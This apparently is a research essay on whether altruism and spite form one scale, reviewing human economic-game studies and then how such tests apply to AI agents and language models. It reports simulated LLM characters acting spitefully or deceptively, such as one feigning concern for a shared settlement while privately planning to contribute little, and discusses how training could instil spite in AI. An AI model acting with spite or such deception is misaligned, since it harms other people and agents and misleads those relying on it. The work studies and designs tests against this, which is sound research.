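Kaufman and colleagues (2019) proposed a "light triad", which consists of treating people as ends in themselves, valuing each person's dignity, and believing that humans are basically good. They compared it with the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy in four samples totaling 1,518 people. The two triads correlated at about −0.5. If each measure had a reliability of 0.8, correcting for measurement error would bring the correlation to about −0.6, still well short of −1.

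Kaufman and colleagues conclude that the light triad is more than the absence of the dark one. That seems right, but it may have little to do with spite and altruism. Neither triad includes a measure of spite, and both cover much besides concern for others. The light triad includes the belief that people are basically good, which a kind person may not hold, and the dark triad includes narcissism, which is largely about admiring oneself. With so much unrelated content, the two measures would not have a perfect negative correlation even if everyone's concern for others lay on one scale.

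### Generosity and punishment in the same people

Games with real money avoid some of these problems, because being generous costs the player money. The largest set of measures comes from *Econographics* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023), which used a paid survey of a representative sample of 1,000 American adults to measure 21 kinds of economic behaviour, eight of them involving other people. The measure of altruism was how much participants gave a stranger in a dictator game. In a trust game, they decided how much money to send to another player, who could return some of it.

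Participants also watched a trust game in which the sender passed on everything and the receiver gave nothing back. Participants could use points to punish either player. About two thirds punished the receiver, and about a third punished the sender, who had done nothing wrong and had nothing left. Chapman and his colleagues call punishing the sender anti-social punishment, and it is the closest thing in the survey to spite. Envy can't explain it, because nobody in the game was worse off than the sender.

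If one scale determined both altruism and anti-social punishment, the third of participants who punished the sender would also be the least generous third. The correlation between generosity and punishing the sender would then be about −0.5, even with measurement reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. The observed correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05.

Chapman and colleagues correct for measurement error by asking many questions twice and using each answer to check the other. They asked about altruism, trust and punishment only once, though, so the correction can do little for the correlations between these measures. Measurement error could still hide a weak negative correlation. But it could reduce a correlation of −0.5 to zero only if the measures were useless, and they clearly aren't, since altruism correlates at 0.60 with trust.

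Chapman and colleagues then summarise the eight social measures with a principal component analysis, which looks for a few combinations of measures that account for most of the variation. Three components account for 68%. Altruism, trust and two measures of returning money belong to the first, the two kinds of punishment to the second, and the dislikes of having more and of having less than others to the third. Generosity and punishment thus appear as separate dimensions. The method extracts each new component at right angles to the previous ones, however, so it favours separate dimensions from the start. The correlations themselves are better evidence:

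| | Altruism | Trust | Anti-social punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-social punishment | 0.05 | −0.05 | |
| Dislike of having more | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Dislike of having less | −0.04 | −0.20 | 0.22 |

The lower two rows fit a single scale better than the top row does. People who trusted others would give up more to avoid being ahead and less to avoid being behind, as expected if they put a positive weight on the other person's payoff. Anti-social punishers showed the opposite pattern. Subtracting the dislike of having less from the dislike of having more gives a rough score for general goodwill, which correlates at about 0.35 with trust, 0.24 with altruism and −0.35 with anti-social punishment.

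So generous people and people who punish the innocent differ in the expected direction when they divide money with a stranger. If this shared goodwill were the only link between the measures, anti-social punishment should correlate with trust at −0.12 or stronger, and with altruism at −0.08 or stronger. The prediction for trust is within the margin of error of the actual figure, but the prediction for altruism is not.

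Something besides ill will must lead people to punish the sender. Almost everyone who did so also punished the receiver, and some may have used the points just because they had them. In the analysis of all 21 measures, punishment and impatience form one component, which correlates at −0.24 with scores on a short intelligence test. Confused or hasty participants would fit this pattern, and they could mask a negative correlation between altruism and spite among everyone else.

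One fixed weight on others' payoffs also can't explain how the dislike of having more than others relates to the dislike of having less. An altruist should mind only having more, so the two dislikes should correlate negatively. They correlate positively, at 0.26, which points to a general dislike of inequality, as in Kerschbamer and Müller's German panel. Chapman and colleagues find that this general dislike is largely unrelated to their generosity component.

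Punishing wrongdoers is a poorer measure of spite. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) collected game decisions from more than 1,400 people, mostly online workers in the United States. People who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and tended to do so again about four months later. Their cooperation was unrelated to how readily they punished norm-breakers or how competitive they were. The competitiveness result is harder to reconcile with one scale than the punishment result, because if there were one scale, people with a strong wish to be ahead should cooperate less.

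Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, repeated part of this work with a representative panel in Norway. Participants could reduce, at no cost, the payoff of whichever of three people had kept the most money. The amount they took away correlated at 0.04 with giving in an earlier dictator game (211 people), 0.05 with contributions to a public good (95 people) and 0.04 with cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma (241 people).

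Under almost any theory, one would expect a correlation near zero here. Altruists may punish a miser on behalf of the people who got less, and spiteful people may do it because they can hurt someone for free. Provocation can also turn a positive weight on another person's welfare negative. The review *Punishment* describes a one-shot public goods game in which free-riders punished as much as cooperators did, which suggests that people punish for different reasons.

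In the Norwegian study, punishment correlated with only one measure of generosity, giving in the same game (0.27). Reigstad and her colleagues suspect that people who intended to punish expected others to do so too, and gave more to protect themselves. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* raises the same objection to many earlier experiments, which measured cooperation while players could be punished. Giving under threat of punishment doesn't show how much people care about others.

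### Giving to and destroying from the same stranger

A direct test has to give the same people the chance both to help and to harm the same target at the same price. Sadrieh and Schröder (2012), in *The Desire to Influence Others*, designed the give-or-destroy game for this purpose. They recruited 170 students leaving a university cafeteria and made half of them dictators. Each dictator had 20 tokens, worth 4 euros, and made ten decisions. In five, they could spend 1 to 5 tokens to raise a stranger's expected payoff by the same amount. In the other five, they could spend the same sums to lower it. One randomly drawn decision counted for payment. The stranger drew their own payment from a bag and couldn't tell whether the dictator had changed its contents.

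Each token spent added or destroyed only one of the other person's tokens. With a fixed weight w on the other person's payoff, giving is therefore worthwhile only if w is above 1, and destroying only if it is below −1. A wish to be ahead also gives no reason to destroy, because both people lose the same amount and the gap between them stays the same. In Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, the spiteful punishment disappeared when harm cost as much as it took away.

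Here it did not. Sadrieh and Schröder counted the dictators who gave or destroyed at least once, grouped by how much the stranger had to begin with:

| Stranger's expected payoff | Gave and destroyed | Only gave | Only destroyed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 32 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 17 | 12 | 3 | 18 |

Of these 50 people, 17 both gave and destroyed. About 12 would have done both if the two acts were independent, and nobody would have if generosity and spite were opposite ends of a single scale. The correlation between giving and destroying was about 0.45. Inequality doesn't explain it, because each dictator faced a stranger with one fixed starting amount, and the pattern was similar whether that stranger was poorer, equally rich or richer.

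Sadrieh and Schröder conclude that about a third of people have a desire to influence others, meaning that they enjoy changing someone's fortunes and don't much mind whether it's for better or worse. Among the 17, those who gave more also destroyed more, with a rank correlation of 0.94. In the notation with separate values for helping (h) and harming (s), their two values are both positive and nearly equal.

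This is the most direct evidence against a single scale, but Sadrieh and Schröder excluded 35 of the 85 dictators because their choices went back and forth as the amounts rose. Random clicking can't explain many of the remaining cases, because random answers would pass this filter only about 4% of the time if it requires willingness to fall as the amount rises. A third of the students may still have misunderstood the task in a consistent way, or thought they were supposed to change things because "modify" was one of the two possible answers to every question.

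To see whether dictators were doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, Sadrieh and Schröder asked another 50 dictators what the experimenters expected. They again kept only people with orderly choices, which left 29. They tested each amount separately and report that these beliefs were related to giving but not to destroying. In their pooled figures, however, dictators destroyed in 35% of the decisions where they thought the experimenters expected it, and in 10% of those where they thought the experimenters expected no destruction. The 35% is uncertain because it rests on only 23 decisions, but the figures do not rule out that dictators destroyed because they thought the experimenters wanted it.

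The pattern also appeared when the stranger could see every choice. Across the original experiment, that version and the two that asked about beliefs, 35 of the 96 dictators with orderly choices destroyed something, and 32 of those 35 also gave. A later paper, *Materialistic, pro-social, anti-social, or mixed* (Sadrieh and Schröder, 2016), again estimates that a third of the population has mixed preferences.

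If malice were a separate motive, it would probably appear more often on its own. Only 3 of the 96 destroyed without giving. Most of the destruction came from people who were also willing to spend money to raise a stranger's payoff, and they don't sound much like Schopenhauer's malicious man. If the desire to influence others is real, we need a second number to describe these people, but that number measures a taste for having an effect rather than ill will.

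Another experiment suggests that the tasks create much of the mixed behaviour. Zhang and Ortmann (2016), in *Pro-social or anti-social, or both?*, had people play both dictator games and joy-of-destruction games. About one in five gave in the first kind and destroyed in the second. When players had more options to choose from, this share fell sharply. The extra options strongly affected how much people gave, but had a much weaker effect on how much they destroyed.

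If people had two stable motives, their choices should not depend so heavily on which other options are available. People who give when giving is the only thing they can do, and destroy when destroying is, may be responding more to the situation than to the stranger. An experimenter could separate a taste for action from concern for others by adding choices in which participants pay to change something that affects nobody. If some of the 17 paid for those changes too, a taste for action would explain their behavior, but the rest would be hard to explain on the one-scale view.

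### Kind to one group and harmful to another

Outside the laboratory, the most familiar people who both help and harm others are devoted to their own side and cruel to the other. A soldier may risk his life for his comrades and also want the enemy to suffer. An observer can't tell the two motives apart from his conduct in battle, because hurting the enemy also protects his comrades.

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) designed a game in which people can help their own group without harming the other. Two groups of three play, and each person has 10 tokens to keep or put into either of two pools. Each token kept is worth 2 units to its owner. Each token put into the first pool gives 1 unit to every member of the contributor's group, including the contributor. Each token put into the second pool does the same and also takes 1 unit from every member of the other group.

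Let g be the weight a player puts on each teammate and o the weight on each opponent. One token is then worth

2 if kept

1 + 2g in the first pool

1 + 2g − 3o in the second pool

The first pool is better than keeping the token when g is above 0.5. The second is better than the first whenever o is below zero. A player who already wants to help the team can therefore harm the opponents without giving up anything more, so even slight hostility should be enough to make them do it.

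Players put almost all their contributions into the pool that helped their own group without affecting the other group. When group members could talk among themselves before playing, they contributed more to this pool but no more to the one that harmed the other group.

An older version of the game has only the harmful pool, and people contribute to that too. When they can help their own side without hurting anyone, though, most do that instead. Their contributions in the older version must have come mainly from loyalty, with the harm as a by-product. As in Zhang and Ortmann's experiment, having few options makes people look more hostile than they are.

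A single scale can explain why talking changed helping without changing harming, although the result resembles evidence for two dimensions. The help went to one set of people, and the harm would have gone to another. Conversation with teammates could therefore raise g and leave o where it was, at zero or slightly above. This explanation requires that a person can place different people at different points on the scale, as Edgeworth assumed when he let sympathy shrink with social distance.

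A player who put the same weight, w, on everyone would value the second pool at 1 − w, and would prefer it to keeping the token only if w were below −1. The few players who chose it are therefore more likely to have put different weights on the two groups. One number for partisanship might describe both weights if the most loyal team members were also the most hostile to opponents, but each group would need its own number if loyalty and hostility varied separately. Neither result would show that spite is a different motive from altruism, because a person could feel one or the other towards each group without ever feeling both towards the same group.

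## How each model would score an AI agent

In these tests, an AI agent can choose between divisions of points or give up some of its own points to destroy another player's, and researchers can score its choices as they would a person's. To see what the scores would mean, it is easiest to start with artificial agents whose preferences we know because we wrote them.

Four of the agents in the table put a fixed weight w on the other party's payoff. One dislikes inequality, with α = 1 and β = 1/3 in Fehr and Schmidt's model, and one answers at random. The last two columns give the highest price of harm each agent would pay, one for when the other party has as much as the agent and one for when the other party has more.

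| Agent | Weight w | Triple Dominance | Slider | Price of harm, equal | Price of harm, someone ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-payoff maximiser | 0 | individualist | individualist, −7.82° to 7.82° | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly spiteful | −0.38 | competitor | individualist, −7.82° | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Competitor | −1 | competitor | competitor, −16.26° | 1 | 1 |
| Harm-seeker | −5 | competitor | competitor, −16.26° | 5 | 5 |
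| Inequality-averse | −0.5 behind, 0.5 ahead | prosocial | prosocial, about 27° | never harms | 0.5 |
| Random | none | usually unclassified | about 22.7° on average | harms half the time at any price | harms half the time at any price |

The mildly spiteful agent would pay 38 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar. It gets two different labels because its weight lies between the two tests' cut-offs. Its slider score also doesn't distinguish it from the own-payoff maximiser, which has no preference on the item where harming the other party doesn't reduce its own payoff, and so may score −7.82 by chance. The two could be separated by requiring the agent to give up 1 point to take 70 from the other party. The maximiser would always refuse, while any agent with a weight below about −0.014 would accept.

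The competitor and the harm-seeker both get the lowest possible slider score, but they would behave very differently if they had the power to do serious damage. The competitor stops once it would lose as much as the victim, while the harm-seeker continues until it would lose five times as much. A test can tell them apart only if the agent has to give up more than the victim loses.

The inequality-averse agent looks kind on both tests because the other party never starts out with more on the items that could reveal hostility. On the slider, the agent chooses 85 each wherever it can, and its choices average 87 for itself and 69 for the other. Yet it would pay up to 50 cents to take a dollar from anyone richer. If half of its choices were made when it was ahead and half when it was behind, a researcher who fitted a single weight to them could easily get a value near zero and call the agent an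 individualist.

An agent that chooses at random usually scores as an individualist or a prosocial on the slider. A paid-destruction task with several prices would reveal the randomness, because the agent would destroy as often when harm is expensive as when it is free.

### Does the agent want the points?

All these scores assume the agent wants points for itself. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, note that a language model has no natural counterpart to the reward that drives an agent in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding what it does. A researcher can tell a language model in a prompt that its choice determines its earnings, but the model never receives any.

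The parameter w compares the value a model places on the other party's points with the value it places on its own. A model that places no value on its own points and slightly prefers that the other party have more will score 61.39 on the slider, the highest possible altruism, without giving up anything it wanted. If it slightly prefers that the other party have less, it will score −16.26 and give up any number of its own points to harm the other party, because it places no value on those points. A researcher therefore has to check that the model prefers more points to fewer when nobody else is affected.

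Researchers can check the tests on agents trained with reinforcement learning. A designer can set the weight w by training an agent on the reward x + w·y instead of x. If the agent learns that reward well, a good test should recover w, so researchers could measure the test's error before using it on agents whose preferences nobody knows.

### Language models on the slider

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave the slider to eight language models: four of OpenAI's GPT models, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Meta's Llama-3.3 and Google's Gemma-4. For each of the six items, they read off the probability that the model would reply with each of the nine option numbers, and used these to calculate the probability of every possible score.

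Every model's average fell between 8 and 37 degrees, which covers the upper part of the individualist range and much of the prosocial range. No model averaged below zero, let alone in the competitor range. The three most common scores in the human sample used for comparison were 8, 35 and 37.

That is weak evidence of goodwill, because an agent that chose at random would also land in the middle of this range. When Saponara and colleagues reversed the order of the nine options, which leaves the payoffs unchanged, the scores tended to fall. A habit of picking the same position every time could produce such a shift. An agent that always answers "1" scores 30.5 degrees in the order they print, which counts as prosocial, and 14.7 degrees in the reversed order, which counts as individualist. The habit would show in the arrow's length, which is about 33 in both orders, below the cut-off of 35 that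 de Matos Fernandes and colleagues used for people.

However, Gemma-4 and GPT-5.4 Nano scored lower when the order of the options was reversed, while GPT-5.4 scored higher. GPT-5.4 was also the most sensitive to the task description. With the options in the usual order, it made self-interested choices as a participant but predicted that a participant would prefer prosocial ones. These results need not be inconsistent, because predicting other people's preferences is a different task from choosing as a participant. But a score from one task can't be used in place of a score from the other.

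The method could also miss rare spite. The researchers could see only the five most likely next words, so at most five of the nine options could get a nonzero probability, and an unlikely hostile answer would count as impossible. They also treated the answers to the six items as independent. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of taking the role of a competitor and otherwise answers like a typical prosocial. If it kept the same role for the whole test, it would get a competitor's score in one test out of ten. The two roles differ on four items, so if each item is a separate draw, the model would give the competitive answer on all four in only one test out of 10,000.

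Saponara and colleagues conclude that the models' scores do not reflect stable, human-like preferences. Their other results support this. The same models played a version of the centipede game in which the pot grows from 40 points to 240 and whoever stops the game gets three quarters of the pot. On average, a model's slider score had no detectable relation to how it played.

Telling the models what orientation to have worked better. The researchers took 56 sets of slider answers from human participants and presented each one to the models as their own earlier choices. The prompt also included the resulting score and label, and an instruction to act accordingly. The more prosocial the assigned profile, the less often the models stopped the game, except at the last move of one version. Assigning profiles brought the models closer to human play, by 25% on average in one version and 36% in the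 other. In the first of these, however, tossing a coin at every move still came closer to human play than six of the eight models did.

The last move of the game is a useful test of the weight. In the version with a fair ending, the player can stop and get 180, leaving 60 for the other, or pass, which gives each of them 140. Passing gives up 40 to raise the other's payoff by 80, so a player with a fixed weight w would pass only if w is above 0.5. On the curve Saponara and colleagues fitted to all the models together, a profile with a slider score of 8 stops 54% of the time and one with a score of 37 stops 33% of the time. The profile with the higher score stops less often, as expected, but a player with a weight of zero would stop every time.

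In the other version, the last pass leaves both players with nothing. The player gives up 180 and the other loses 60, so the player sacrifices 3 for every 1 it destroys. Only an agent that puts a weight below −3 on the other's payoff would choose this. Yet in the fitted curve, models pass about 10% of the time with a profile of 8 and 7% with a profile of 37.

Spite is an unlikely explanation for the destruction of the money. Three of the eight models passed a comprehension test on the game less than 23% of the time, and two of these almost always failed a question about who would receive what. The models' assigned orientation had little effect on how often they destroyed the money, but the effect was in the direction a single scale predicts. A paid-destruction test on an AI agent needs a comprehension check, or it will sometimes count confusion as extreme malice.

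### Orientations assigned by prompt

Other researchers use orientations to give simulated characters different personalities. Their results can show how a model behaves when asked to be competitive, if the game lets competitive agents act differently from selfish ones.

Slumbers and colleagues had five characters, all played by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, run a settlement on Mars. Each could spend time on shared infrastructure or on projects that earned points. The researchers gave the characters SVO angles of −15, 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees. The character at −15 degrees spent about 3 units of time per round on the infrastructure and ended with about 10 points. The one at 60 degrees spent about 7 units and ended with about 4 points. Given the chance to earn points by damaging the settlement, the character at −15 degrees took it 60% of the time and the one at 60 degrees took it 20% of the time.

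This shows that the model could act out the difference between selfless and less selfless characters, but not that the character at −15 degrees was spiteful. Everything that character did also earned it points, so an agent maximising only its own payoff would have had reason to do the same.

The angle is ambiguous. Slumbers and colleagues define it by an agent's own reward and the average reward of the others, so −15 degrees means a weight of −0.27 on that average, or about −0.07 for each of four others. But they take their labels from the slider, where any score below −12.04 is competitive. An agent with a weight of −0.27 towards one other person would score −7.82 on the slider and count as an individualist. The language model probably responds to the description that comes with the angle rather than working out a weight, but the angle could mislead a reader who compares such studies with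 human data.

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, use a prompt that describes competitive people as striving to maximise their own outcomes, seeking to minimise the other person's and finding satisfaction in winning. This description combines individualism, aggression and competition. They give competitive leaders angles between −12.04 and −45 degrees and leave out more aggressive types as too extreme for leaders, so the simulation has no counterpart to the harm-seeker in the table.

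The leaders in this study belonged to fishing communities that shared a lake holding 100 tons of fish. In five settings, with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash playing all the parts, a permanent competitive leader took between 40 and 65 tons in the first month, and the lake always collapsed. Individualistic leaders took 5 to 26 tons a month, which comes to only about 24 to 35 tons in total when multiplied by the number of months their lakes lasted. Because the competitive leaders caught more overall, greed is enough to explain what they did, even though they appear to have sacrificed their own future to ruin everyone else's.

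In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) also studies a shared resource but leaves out the competitive category. The study had two people label 360 samples of the models' reasoning as prosocial or individualistic, rather than assigning orientations to the models. Borah explains that a competitive orientation requires explicit attention to the difference between one's own payoff and other people's, while his agents try to maximise their own. That may be true of most of them, but a labeller who found spiteful reasoning would have had no label for it.

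The payoffs wouldn't have revealed spite either. Four agents take money from a common pool, and each also receives a quarter of whatever remains. In the last round, when there are no later rounds to consider, taking another 3 units earns an agent 1 unit directly and costs all four agents 0.75 each. The agent gains 0.25 overall and the others lose a total of 2.25. An agent that gives the others' payoffs less than 1/9 the weight of its own therefore takes as much as it can, whether it is mildly kind, selfish or spiteful.

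In one version of this game, a "king" moves last and can take everything that remains. When GPT-4o-mini played all the roles, the pool collapsed in the first round and the four agents earned a total of 42. When GPT-4o played them, the king held back, the pool lasted all twelve rounds and the group earned 953. Judged by outcome alone, the GPT-4o-mini king gave up more than 200 compared with the GPT-4o game and reduced the others' earnings by nearly 700, as if its weight on their payoffs were below about −0.3. But its reasoning was about maximising its own payoff. It seems to have planned badly, even though the same model scored perfectly when Borah asked it separately how much an agent could take without shrinking the pool. Fitting a utility function to its choices would misclassify this mistake as spite.

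The agents' reasoning is therefore more useful evidence than what they say to one another. In the Mars simulation by Slumbers and colleagues, the character at −15 degrees told the others that the settlement's health came first, while privately planning to contribute very little. Reasoning can also sound prosocial for selfish reasons, since an agent that maximises only its own payoff has reason to talk about sustainability when a lasting pool would increase that payoff.

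*SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the motives. It contains 153 branching stories in which a model chooses what the main character says. It classifies each story by whether the character pursues or sacrifices their own interests and whether they prioritise or neglect other people's. "Competition" combines self-interest with neglect of others, and "conflict" combines self-sacrifice with neglect of others. This separates selfish harm from self-sacrificing harm, although neglect can mean indifference as well as hostility. The models preferred positive social behaviour even when it made the character fail. But only 20 of the stories were antisocial, partly because the writers found few examples to draw on, so hostile behaviour is again the part of the scale with the least data.

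### Spite "at least under some conditions"

A mild dislike of others' success would matter little in an AI agent that only divided points, but it could matter more in a conflict between powerful agents. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton examine this risk in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent the worst outcomes of advanced AI. They call an agent spiteful if, "at least under some conditions", it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences.

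Suppose two agents could settle a dispute peacefully, and each would lose 10 if they fought. An own-payoff maximiser values the fight at −10. The mildly spiteful agent in the table also counts each unit the other loses as a gain of 0.38, so it values the fight at −6.2. A pure competitor values it at 0. Macé and colleagues add that spite makes victory more attractive, because the loser ends up with less. They note that spite doesn't have to make conflict more damaging overall, and an opponent who knows about it may give way. Still, a weight between −0.43 and 0 can change whether an agent fights, even though the slider classes all agents in that range as individualists.

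Macé and colleagues' definition of spite covers more than a fixed negative weight on others' payoffs. They distinguish a general wish to frustrate others, a wish to harm wrongdoers and a wish to harm members of a particular group. Consider an agent that puts a weight of 0.5 on a stranger's payoff and −2 on the payoff of anyone who has wronged it. It scores 37.09 on the slider, counts as prosocial on the Triple Dominance Measure and refuses to harm a stranger even when harm is free. After an injury, it would pay 2 to destroy 1 of the wrongdoer's payoff. This agent is spiteful by their definition, but no test that uses a passive stranger would detect its spite.

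They think unconditional spite is rare in people but the wish to punish wrongdoers is widespread. If AI systems pick up spite from human examples, they will probably pick up this wish to punish, which these tests miss.

The word "intrinsically" makes the definition hard to apply. An agent that punishes a cheat only to prevent more cheating isn't spiteful, even if it makes the same choices as an agent that enjoys the punishment. It is also unclear whether a competitor or an inequality-averse agent qualifies, since the first wants a lead and the second wants the gap to close. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need a clearer idea of what would count as strong evidence.

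They describe four ways training could produce spite. One is that a reputation for spite can raise an agent's income. In an ultimatum game over 10, a responder with a weight of −0.5 rejects any offer below 3.33. A proposer who knows this has to offer at least that much to avoid rejection, while an own-payoff maximiser would accept an offer close to zero. Training that rewards income could therefore favour the spiteful responder. But if proposers can't tell which type of responder they face, the spiteful one gets no higher offers and loses the income from those it rejects.

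A system could also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate when it does them no good. Or it could learn to punish for a good reason but do so too harshly. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that all cooperate because each would punish a single defection for ever. Since nobody defects during training, the punishment never happens and training can't correct its harshness, so the agents would look peaceful until something went wrong.

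### Ranked contests

The last and most direct route is for developers to keep whichever agent scores highest. Harming a rival then helps an agent survive even when it lowers the agent's own score. Suppose an agent can choose between 10 for each player and 9 for itself with 5 for its rival. The first option gives the agent a higher score, but the second wins it the match, so selecting match winners favours the second. Over many such matches, the survivors will behave as if they put a weight of −1 on the rival's score, giving up their own points whenever the rival loses more.

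Selecting agents for relative performance can create a strong pressure towards spite or almost none, depending on whom the developers compare. If they rank 1,000 agents by total score, taking 5 points from one opponent lowers the average of the other 999 by only 0.005, so an agent that gives up a point to do it falls further behind the average. The same dilution makes spite towards random members of a large biological population disadvantageous. If the developers instead pick the winner of each pair, taking 5 points from the opponent improves the agent's relative score by the full 5 points, minus the point it gave up.

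When only the top agent survives, an agent's success depends on its lead over its best rival. An agent with 9 points gains by pulling down a rival with 10, but gains nothing by harming one with 2. It might learn to want a lead over everyone, or it might learn only to attack whoever is in front. The one-scale model could detect a general desire to lead but could easily miss attacks aimed only at the leader.

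Selfish and spiteful agents play constant-sum games identically, so training on these games doesn't reward spite over selfishness. The agent could learn either, and the difference will appear only when it plays a game in which both sides can lose.

Macé and colleagues propose selecting agents on absolute scores, replacing constant-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, and filtering out examples of human spite. They are not confident that these measures would work on an AI system whose training had otherwise gone wrong, because it is unclear how early habits shape an agent's eventual goals. The measures could also hurt an AI system with good aims, which might get worse deals if its rivals knew it was less inclined to fight. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since rivals may know little about the system's preferences or may have committed themselves already.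 How urgent the problem is depends on how developers train their systems, and Macé and colleagues say they would revise their view accordingly.

### What a set of tests would need

Macé and colleagues also call for tests of spite. The choices below would cover most of the gaps described so far. The agent starts with 100 points, and so does the other party unless the table lists a different amount.

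| Choice offered | What a reliable yes would suggest |
|---|---|
| Take 10 from an equal for free | a negative weight, or no preference |
| Give up 3 to take 10 from an equal | a weight below −0.3 |
| Give up 12 to take 10 from an equal | a weight below −1.2, which a wish to be ahead can't explain |
| Give up 3 to take 10 from someone who has 150 | spite, envy or a dislike of inequality |
| Give up 3 to give 10 to an equal | a weight above 0.3 |
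| Give up 3 to change nothing | confusion, a taste for acting or no interest in points |

The last choice is a control for all the others, and doing nothing should always be one of the options.

The researcher should also vary the other party, who could be a stranger, someone who has harmed the agent, a member of a rival group, a human or another copy of the same model. An agent that treats them all alike places a nearly fixed weight on others' welfare. If its behaviour changes only after it has been harmed, the researcher needs to know whether it is punishing to deter. Deterrence has no point in a final round when the victim will never learn who did the harm, so an agent that still punishes there at a loss to itself either wants the harm or is following a rule it learned elsewhere. Its private reasoning may help to show which.

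An AI model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may reject a button marked "destroy" but choose a division of points that leaves the other party just as badly off. Offering the same outcomes in both forms would test for this. If the AI's choices differed, its treatment of harm would depend on more than the final payoffs, which separate parameters for helping and harming allow. Borah did a simple check of this kind by replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral names. The two AI models he tested behaved almost exactly as before, so the labels did not cause their behaviour in that game.

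The amounts should also be new. The slider's items were published in 2011, and a model trained on text about them may reproduce the answers in that text. Slumbers and colleagues chose the Mars game partly because language models' training data includes so much about the standard games.

Repetition matters most for rare behaviour. If a model harms someone in 1 out of 100 runs, a researcher needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Those runs should vary the phrasing and the order of the options, because repeating an identical prompt shows only how the model responds to that prompt.

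Repetition also lets researchers offer a language model the chance to help a stranger and the chance to harm the same stranger, each from exactly the same starting point and with no memory of the other. This is impossible with people, who would remember the first choice when making the second. If the model reliably paid 3 to give an equal 10 and also reliably paid 3 to take 10 from the same equal, no single weight on the other's payoff could explain both choices. If it did each only in some runs, its weight might vary from run to run. The researcher would then have to offer both choices within one conversation to see whether the model helps and harms in the same runs.
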